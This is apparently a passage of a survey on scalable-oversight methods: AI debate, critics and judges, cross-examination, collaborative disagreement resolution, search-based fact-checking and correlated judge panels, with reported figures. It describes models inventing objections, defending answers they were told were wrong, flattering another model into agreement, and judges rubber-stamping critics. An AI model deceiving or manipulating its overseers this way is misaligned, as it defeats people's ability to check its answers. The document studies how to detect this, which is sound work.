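| gpt-oss-120B | 47% | 4% | 83% | 21% |
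| Qwen3.5-35B | 63% | 16% | 67% | 19% |

An objection from gpt-oss-120B was almost as reliable as one from the larger Qwen model, but gpt-oss-120B missed more than half of the wrong answers. Opus 4.6 missed about as many, but its judge still improved because that judge had been much worse on its own. How much a critic helps therefore depends on how well the judge does without one.

A critic that is weaker than the judge overall could still help if it caught errors the judge tended to miss and the judge could recognise the critic's good objections.

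### Does the judge check?

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Generator and critic / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
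|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that did not benefit from debate checked less once a critic was present. They seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking for themselves.

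In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its subtrees. The program allowed totals that no tree could have, but the Qwen judge accepted the program after working through the problem's sample cases. In the debate, the critic explained why the smallest possible total was higher than the program assumed. The judge then checked the program on three nodes and a total of 3, a case neither side had tested, and found that it built a tree with a total of 5.

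In another problem, gpt-oss-120B correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero, but it was wrong about what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge accepted the program with 99% confidence, citing a special rule for zero that the code did not contain.

Nobody checked Claude's ratings by hand, and a judge can write out a derivation that simply arrives at the critic's answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the judges less favorably in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the same project. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect the judge was mostly "just rubber stamping" the critic's verdict.

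Part of that drop must come from difficulty, since questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. But the same judge seemed to check its work in 98% of correct debate verdicts. The arithmetic depends on how much more often a judge upholds sound objections than unsound ones, and the checking rate doesn't measure that.

On all three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score was within about 3 points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without the judge. The judge becomes important when the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had no particular incentive to deceive.

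### Invented objections

The critics objected to a correct answer in 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues say the rate is higher for programming because false objections are easier to make plausible there. A made-up rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples, whereas a false account of what a program does can convince a judge who isn't running it.

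In one such case, the larger Qwen critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The generator pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated its account. The mistake may have been unintentional, but the judge still had to spot it.

Judges also invented bugs. In another debate, the generator and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge rejected the program because it thought one line would overwrite the end of a list, although the previous line prevented that. The judge had been instructed to look for a failing case of its own, which may have encouraged it to make one up.

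### What rebuttals add

Elasky and colleagues found that judges did as well with only the answer and the critic's opening statement as with the full debate, even though a reply from the generator might be expected to protect right answers against invented objections. On the three pairings where debate helped, verdicts with and without the later speeches agreed in 94% to 99% of cases, and the macro-F1 scores did not differ significantly.

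Rebuttals had more influence on the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. They changed 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but didn't improve its macro-F1 score, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones.

Leaving out the rebuttals also saves money. A puzzle cost about $0.49 with a full debate between the Gemini models and about $0.13 with only the critic's opening. A second independent consultant is no substitute for the critic, since adding one made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

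This finding applies to models not trained to win debates. A critic trained to win might make more misleading objections, and the generator's reply could then matter more. Human judges may also need the later rounds, since some judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment made mistakes by stopping too soon.

### How far the result holds

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and to verify the answer independently. For the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues tried a shorter prompt without these warnings, and also a stronger judge, the same model as the critic:

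| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, shorter prompt | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, shorter prompt | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.9 points (*p* = 0.12) |

Scores hardly changed with debate but rose a lot with consultancy. About half of the original 14-point gap therefore came from a prompt that made the judge worse at consultancy. With gpt-oss-20B, however, the shorter prompt lowered scores in every condition, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

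Five pairings are also very few to infer a rule from. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairings above the other two by chance one time in ten. The same two pairings also failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show what happens when a good critic is paired with a judge who doesn't check, or a poor critic with one who does.

In the forum post, Elasky and colleagues add mathematics problems, which bring the total to eight combinations of model and subject. They report that debate beat consultancy on five of them. In one of the new successes, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 with debate and 0.68 with consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the answer. Debate beat consultancy here only because consultancy lowered the judge's score. Debate lowered the smallest judge's score to 0.58, from 0.63 when it saw only the answer.

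A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split between acceptance and rejection, so debate could appear to help just because judges accept fewer answers. Two results largely answer this objection. Elasky and colleagues calculated in reply that, for the larger Qwen pairing, a judge who accepted answers at random would score 0.498 at the acceptance rate in debate and 0.487 at the rate in consultancy. That difference is about one point, far less than the 14 they had measured. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three original pairings where debate had helped.

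The same commenter's more serious objection is that the critic is free to agree. This makes the protocol look like a "scaffolded grader", a way of arranging prompts so that models mark answers better, rather than a test of whether a judge can cope with an adversary. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates aren't adversarial. They chose the design to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and plan to test models under training pressure.

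Another commenter pointed out that the critic and the judge always came from the same model family. Related models might understand each other unusually well, which would make debate look more effective than it is, or they might share blind spots, which would make it look less effective. Elasky and colleagues think shared blind spots are more likely, and said they would test pairings from different families.

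### Testing a critic before relying on it

Elasky and colleagues propose an audit before anyone uses a critic to label answers. The developer takes a small sample of the intended task with known correct verdicts. The judge rules on each answer alone, and the critic classifies the same answers. If the critic isn't clearly better than the judge, the developer shouldn't expect debate to help. The developer also needs to find out whether the judge checks objections or just repeats them.

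If the judge fails that part, its prompt could require it to name the strongest check that would settle the disagreement. Elasky and colleagues also recommend rewarding critics for objections the judge can test, such as an input on which a program fails, rather than for simply disagreeing. The critic should still be allowed to agree, and the judge should be allowed to conclude that neither side has supported its claim.

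A small sample may not be enough to estimate how often the critic catches wrong answers. If 20 of 100 answers were wrong and the critic caught 16 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If it caught 80% of 200 wrong answers, the range would be 74% to 85%, but with 20% of answers wrong, the developer would need to label 1,000 answers to find that many.

The audit would also be more informative if it directly measured how often the judge upholds sound and unsound objections. A developer could insert bugs into working programs, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did, and show the judge both true and false reports of bugs. The audit requires correct labels, which can be hard to get even for code. Elasky and colleagues exposed many faulty tests when they ran debates on another set of programming problems.

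## Cross-examination and narrowing the dispute

Cross-examination means questioning a model to test whether its claims are consistent. A judge who cannot tell whether a claim is true may still notice when the model contradicts itself. For example, someone who saw a car accident can answer an unexpected question about the weather from memory, but someone who made the story up has to invent an answer on the spot that fits everything they have already said.

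Consistency is an imperfect sign of truth. A model that learned a false date in training may give the same date every time, and an honest model may contradict itself because it misread a question.

### One model questions another

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model, the examiner, question another about a factual claim:

1. The model states its answer to a question as a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera".
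2. The examiner writes questions about the claim, and the model answers them one at a time.
3. The examiner asks follow-up questions until it has none left or reaches a limit of five turns.
4. The examiner says whether the claim is correct. An unclear verdict counts as a rejection.

The examiner therefore acts as both critic and judge. In the Hera example, it asks who the Greek god of marriage is, and the model answers Hymenaeus. Asked about Hera, the model calls her the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner concludes that the claim was wrong.

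Cohen and colleagues tested claims that GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B made in answer to 1,000 questions from each of four sets of short factual questions (LAMA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA). The examiners rejected more than 70% of the false claims, and more than 80% of the claims they rejected were false. The share of true claims they rejected depends on how often the model was wrong. ChatGPT got 19% of the LAMA questions wrong and 54% of the PopQA questions. If an examiner rejected exactly 70% of the false claims and exactly 80% of its rejections were correct, it would reject about 4% of the true claims on LAMA and 21% on PopQA.

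This was an easy test because the models had no incentive to defend their claims. In the Hera example, the model abandoned its claim at the first question, whereas a model trained to win would probably have answered Hera again. The model also saw the earlier questions and answers each time it replied, which would have helped it keep a false story consistent. The examiner was not always weaker than the model it questioned, since ChatGPT played both parts in some tests.

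Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) report a similar experiment with newer models in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. One model gives an answer and subclaims that support it. A second model, the questioner, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest part, and the first model can then add support or change its answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The table shows how often the questioner accepted an answer that the first model had never changed.

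| Questions | Model questioned / questioner | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
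| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku could tell right answers from wrong ones on the science questions, but on the harder exam it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

They also tested deliberate lies on GPQA Diamond by giving Sonnet the right answer to each question and telling it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6%). When they also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.31). Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, but those mistakes came from questions that Sonnet found hard, whereas the lies covered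 the whole set. Sonnet also had no training in persuading Haiku.

### Questioning an earlier copy

A debater that sees the whole exchange can reinterpret its earlier words to avoid an objection. Suppose it says that most trials of a cancer drug were successful. Its opponent shows that patients lived no longer in most of the trials, and the debater replies that "successful" meant the tumours shrank. If the opponent had instead disputed that the tumours shrank, the debater could have said it meant that patients lived longer.

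Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a remedy in their 2020 account of experiments with debate. It relies on the fact that a model, unlike a human witness, can be copied:

1. The experimenter keeps a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement.
2. The opponent later asks this copy what "successful" meant.
3. The copy has seen nothing of the later argument, so it doesn't know which meaning would help its side.
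4. The judge holds the debater to the copy's answer.

If the copy answers that it meant survival, the opponent's evidence counts against the claim, and if it answers that it meant tumours, the opponent can argue against that instead. A question like this would have helped in the Hera example, where the examiner never asked what the model meant by "god". The claim is defensible if the word includes goddesses.

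A debater could still choose a misleading meaning in advance, or the copy could answer with another vague term. The method also doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because if the debater can't locate the error in its own argument, its copy can't either.

### When the judge asks the questions

Khan and colleagues found that letting the judge question the debaters did not improve accuracy, though the idea seems sensible because the judge knows what it is unsure about. In their interactive debates, the judge could question either debater after the first and second of three rounds. This made no difference to people's accuracy, but on a set of 400 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo questioning the debaters, every model judge was less accurate than in ordinary debates.

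Elasky and colleagues also found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B, and they left this step out of their main experiments. They don't give figures for those runs, and Khan and colleagues' human test used only 47 questions, so a small benefit is still possible.

One likely reason is that the opponent already challenges the other side's claims, whereas a judge who hasn't read the story may not know what to ask. In the dispute about the alien ship, for example, the judge would have had no reason to ask about the line that settled it. Even a good question might get a misleading answer, which the judge would still have to recognise as misleading.

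Questions may be more useful when there is no opponent. Khan and colleagues extended some consultancies to as many as six rounds, with a model asking questions between rounds. Judges' accuracy rose because consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive. The researchers think the questions may have made judges less likely to defer to the consultant. Extra rounds of debate didn't raise accuracy.

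### Questions with a known chance of finding an error

A judge who doesn't know what to ask can choose questions at random if they have a complete list. Zhang and colleagues use this idea to analyse how one person could question one model about a fixed claim. They adapt interactive proofs from complexity theory, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. They also allow for a verifier who makes mistakes.

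The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Before asking anything, the organiser writes down every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so checking one at random has at least a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the conflict, whatever the model says. Questions about what the sessions cover may help the organiser understand the schedule, but they don't count as evidence because they have no known chance of exposing a conflict.

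The organiser keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at 1. A failed check means rejection, and each passed check multiplies the total by 1/*r*, where

*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Here *q* is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correct check, and *c* is a lower limit on the chance that the organiser does the check correctly. The organiser accepts the claim when the total reaches 1/*δ*. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim is then at most *δ*, even if the model adapts its answers to the questions.

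With 100 requirements, *q* is 0.99. If *c* is 0.9, *r* is 0.991, and the organiser needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of a false acceptance down to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would be quicker. It takes 200 checks and would miss a single conflict only 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent. The guarantee for true claims is also weak with this many checks, because the proof allows for any mistake leading to a rejection. When *c* is 0.9, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is already down to 35% after ten checks.

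The method works better when each check is likely to expose an error. To test whether a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, one can choose a random vector *v* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. If *C* is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues with assumed rates of human error, five such checks limit false acceptances to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort. But if direct multiplication is somewhat easier than they assumed, its rate falls to 3.4%, which also meets their 5% target.

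Nobody has measured how reliably people carry out such checks. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

The guarantee also comes from the checks rather than from questioning the model. The matrix test, for instance, works on a written answer alone. Most factual disputes don't come with a suitable list of checks. If someone claims that a drug works, it's hard to see how anyone could list simple requirements, at least one of which must fail if the claim is false.

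### Looking for the crux together

In debate, each side narrows the dispute to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead instruct two models to narrow it together, and either model may change its answer. The method borrows from human mediation, where the parties look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on.

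One of their questions asks for the intermediate result needed to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. GPT-4o answered 6. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o's only route to 24 was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. The crux is therefore whether the solution has to use all four numbers, which the rules require. In the debate, GPT-4o had to keep defending 6 for five rounds, even after it admitted the other solution was valid.

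Disagreement resolution would let it concede:

1. Both models answer the question separately. The protocol applies if they disagree.
2. Each model reads the other's reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, or for up to five turns.
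5. The judge reads their final positions and chooses an answer. It may reject an answer on which both models agree.

If the judge accepts every agreed answer, its accuracy is

accuracy = *T* + *jD*

where *T* is the share of disputes in which both models settle on the truth, *D* is the share in which they still disagree at the end, and *j* is the judge's accuracy on those remaining disputes. Suppose both models settle on the truth in 55% of cases and on the error in 20%, and the judge is right in 55% of the other 25%. Its accuracy is 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.25, or about 69%. In a debate, neither side can change its answer, so the judge has to decide every case and gets 55% right, assuming it does equally well on all of them.

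The judge's ability makes little difference in this example. A judge who guessed at random in the remaining disputes would score 67.5%, and one who decided them all correctly would score 80%. In the other 20% of cases, both models settle on the error, so the judge's decisions in the disputes can't correct them.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that disagreement resolution is at least as accurate as debate when the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated. They show that both models settle on the truth with probability at least 1 − 8*β*, where *β* is the worse of the two models' Brier scores. But the experiments counted "high" confidence as only 75%. Even a model that was always right and highly confident would therefore have a Brier score of 0.0625, which makes the guaranteed probability 50%, no better than a coin toss.

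### What the experiments found

The experiments used 620 disputes over questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam. In each dispute, exactly one of the two models initially answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table gives average accuracy for each pair of models.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
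|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. But debate was a weak baseline. Since one of the two models was always right, choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did better when they read two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. A judge who always accepted the stronger model's first answer would have scored 64.6%, more than disagreement resolution did on average.

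The comparison with the unaided judge is also misleading. Jiang and colleagues take its 19.6% accuracy as confirmation that the judges were much weaker than the models they supervised. But the judge had to choose from all the options, while the researchers selected questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. The two models' accuracies therefore average 50%, however capable they are.

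A follow-up test gives better evidence that the discussions helped. The researchers dropped questions until each model was right about half the time, so that always believing the same model was no better than chance. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, averaging about 59% accuracy against 42%. The models must therefore have moved towards the truth more often than away from it. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o and Claude, where accuracy was only about 35%.

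### When both models settle on the error

The judges contributed very little to these results. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two models ended up agreeing in 607 of 619 completed disputes, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in all but two. Its accuracy figures imply that more than 200 of those agreed answers were wrong. In those cases, the judge received two arguments for the same answer and a note that the models agreed. Its instructions allowed it to overrule them, but it behaved much like OpenTrust, the judge that accepts whatever the consultant says.

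Jiang and colleagues point out that this makes the method suitable for very weak judges, because it spares them a decision they can't make. When the researchers compared judges of different ability, with GPT-4o and Claude as the models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but was about 3 points worse for the stronger ones.

A concession would be useful evidence if models mostly gave up wrong answers. The shares of moves that Jiang and colleagues report imply the following rates per turn:

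| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always switched to the other model's answer, whether or not its own was right, so the judge could learn almost nothing from its concessions. Kimi was much more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, which may help explain why its pair did better. The models were about as confident after choosing a wrong answer as after choosing a right one, so their confidence didn't indicate which answers were right.

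The method also assumes that both models cooperate. Jiang and colleagues say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But disagreement resolution looks more vulnerable, because a dishonest model only has to persuade the other model to give in, and then the judge has no dispute to settle. In debate, an honest model has to keep arguing, so the judge at least hears its case.

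They came closest to testing this in an experiment on 126 GPQA questions, where they told one model to flatter the other and do whatever would get it to agree. Accuracy stayed between 67% and 68%. However, they never told a model to defend an answer it believed was wrong.

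## Evidence from outside the dispute

When both models agree on the same wrong answer, a judge who reads only what they write has little chance of noticing. Evidence that neither model controls could help. The judge might search for documents, run a program, ask another model or, in an experiment, look at an answer key. A quote verified as genuine doesn't qualify, because a debater still chose it.

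### Searching for documents

Fact-checking systems usually start by breaking an answer into statements small enough to look up. *HALU-J* (Wang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps that earlier systems shared: extracting the claims from a response, searching for evidence on each, and deciding whether the evidence supports it. An answer about Concorde might yield one statement about when the plane entered service and another about which countries built it. A search can expose a mistake in either statement, but it won't show that the answer left out something important.

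*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) describes one of those earlier systems, in which a language model split long answers into statements and checked each with Google searches. The system agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 statements. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with the system in 76. The annotators were evidently a poor standard, but the researchers were judging their own system, and they didn't recheck statements on which the system and the annotators agreed.

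More recent systems let models search while they debate. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), one debater retrieves passages from a document collection and the other uses a search engine. Each writes a new query every round. If they still disagree after the last round, a judge reads the debate, with scores for how relevant each side's answers were and how closely they followed the evidence. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), three models debate for two rounds. Under one of its rules, they may search before the first round and must search before the second only if they disagree.

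Both designs save effort when the models agree, but a shared mistake could get through in those cases. Three models confident of the same false claim might never search for evidence about it. The debaters also write the queries, so they choose what to search for even though the documents come from outside the dispute.

Extra documents can make a judge's verdicts less accurate. Wang and colleagues took claims that each came with one useful passage and added other passages. Some were irrelevant, some covered the same subject without settling the claim, and some were meant to mislead without contradicting the truth. GPT-4o scored 88% in the test with single passages and 83% in the test with extra ones, while Qwen1.5-7B fell from 79% to 49%. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to sort passages by relevance scored about 90% on both tests, though its training passages came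 from the same process as the test passages.

A judge can reach the wrong verdict even when it has the right passage. For example, Mistral-7B wrote that the Aegean Sea and the Black Sea are close to each other, but still accepted the claim that they are far apart.

### When sources conflict

A judge who finds two documents that contradict each other has to decide which to believe. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on such conflicts. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. A debater could presumably exploit this by citing several pages that all copied the same mistake. A prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026) addresses this kind of error by telling the model to consider the quality and recency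 of its sources instead of simply siding with the majority.

Some systems resolve conflicts between facts before the debate starts, by retrieving one fact and discarding the rest. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing the debaters all the conflicting facts in ranked order. Showing the conflict raised the F1 score by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.41) and reduced the number of planted falsehoods that succeeded from 22 to 7 out of 122.

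Once the debaters could see the conflicts, filtering facts by how trustworthy they seemed lowered F1 by 0.075. Perhaps the filter removed useful facts that the debaters would have weighed correctly. When a filter leaves only the winning fact, debaters also can't know that it was disputed.

### Searching with an answer in mind

People who check an AI system's answer have usually read it first. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well they do. The study recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Every question had two possible answers. For each one, participants went through these steps:

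1. They said how likely each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were mostly but not always right.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
5. They gave their final probabilities.

About half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, so anyone who accepted all its answers unread would have scored 75%. Participants' final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, which was not a significant difference. Each participant spent roughly 16 hours on research and, on average, was no more accurate than OpenTrust.

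Participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they searched, even when the answer was wrong, although it rose less in those cases. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One participant who researched a medical question found "no information which specifically disputed" the answer and concluded that it must be correct.

This reasoning is partly right. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the system is right 75% of the time, finding no contradiction should raise confidence in its answer to 80%, and finding one should lower it to 33%. Most searches about a wrong answer would make a careful person slightly more confident. But the occasional large drops would outweigh those increases, so average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to 66%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

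Recchia and colleagues favour confirmation bias as an explanation. Participants may have taken support for any part of GPT-4's answer as support for its conclusion. They may also have overestimated how likely their own searches were to expose a mistake. If 20 minutes of reading about surgery would hardly ever expose one, finding nothing is almost no evidence that the answer is right. The list of questions didn't solve this problem. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

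The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer. Twelve wrong answers is also a small sample. The researchers caution that their result concerns simple protocols and provides little evidence about multi-round debate.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose someone knows 40 answers out of 100, and the model is right on 70% of all the questions and on 70% of those the person doesn't know. Together they would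 get 82 right, even if the person caught none of the model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions. The advantage over the model alone would disappear if the model were also right on every question the person could answer.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, since harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and harder questions, those who chatted with GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time (*p* = 0.003). Another group also read a short argument for each answer and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

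Someone checking an answer would benefit from first asking what they would expect to find if it were wrong, and how likely they would be to find it in the time available. They could also research the rival answer as though they were trying to confirm it. Debate divides this work between two searchers with opposite aims, which ought to help. However, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. Hiding the model's answer may not be enough either, because a judge can often guess what the model would say.

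### Tools that only the debaters have

A calculator or a test run can settle some claims without anyone's opinion. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a calculator to widen the gap between debaters and judge. Their debaters and consultants were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge, GPT-4o mini, never had a calculator. The questions were 100 grade-school math problems, each with a plausible wrong answer.

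They measured whether each protocol favoured truth-telling with the agent score difference. For this experiment they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which makes the measure equal to

2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false))

It ranges from −2 to 2, and a higher score means that a model gains more by arguing for the right answer.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
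| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The judge alone can serve as a baseline here because a sycophantic model would argue for whatever the judge already believes. Debate improved on that baseline only modestly. Its scores correspond to a judge assigning about 85% probability to the right answer, compared with 81% for the judge alone.

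Consultancy did far worse. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the judge's questions gave consultants more opportunity to manipulate it. The consultants' instructions may also have contributed, since they included a line saying it did not matter whether the arguments were correct. The instructions for the other protocols had no such line.

The averages combine results from models with and without calculators, so they don't show how much the calculators helped. The calculators may not have helped much. The researchers told the model that wrote the wrong answers to avoid simple arithmetic slips, because debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make them. Most disputes were therefore about how to set up the problem, which a calculator can't settle. For harder tasks, the researchers suggest running code, searching the web and checking formal proofs. They also recommend looking at a protocol's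 worst scores as well as its average, since one dangerous answer that gets through could matter more than many harmless ones.

### What a second opinion is worth

Asking another model is easier than finding a test, but it helps only if that model makes different mistakes. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, a critic's objection raised the chance that an answer was wrong from 20% to 57%. An objection from a second, equally good critic whose mistakes were independent of the first's would raise it to 88%. If the second critic made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 57%.

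Panels of judges usually fall somewhere in between. Researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. If *ρ* is 0, all the judges count. If it is 1, they count as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers a panel that checked product labels for online shops.

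| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier models and 5 small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

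Adding judges of the same kind soon stops helping, because *n*_eff cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 2.6 for Kohli's panel. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 main questions, and they were wrong on 9% of those.

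Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. Mixing families had a clearer benefit in the *SynthAVE* panel, where correlations were 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them. The panel also outperformed each of its judges.

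Mixing strong and weak models produced the most independent errors in Hossain and colleagues' experiments. The correlation between a frontier model's errors and a small open model's averaged only 0.07. But on one set of questions, the mixed panel of eleven models was less accurate than the three frontier models from different companies (91.5% versus 93.3%).

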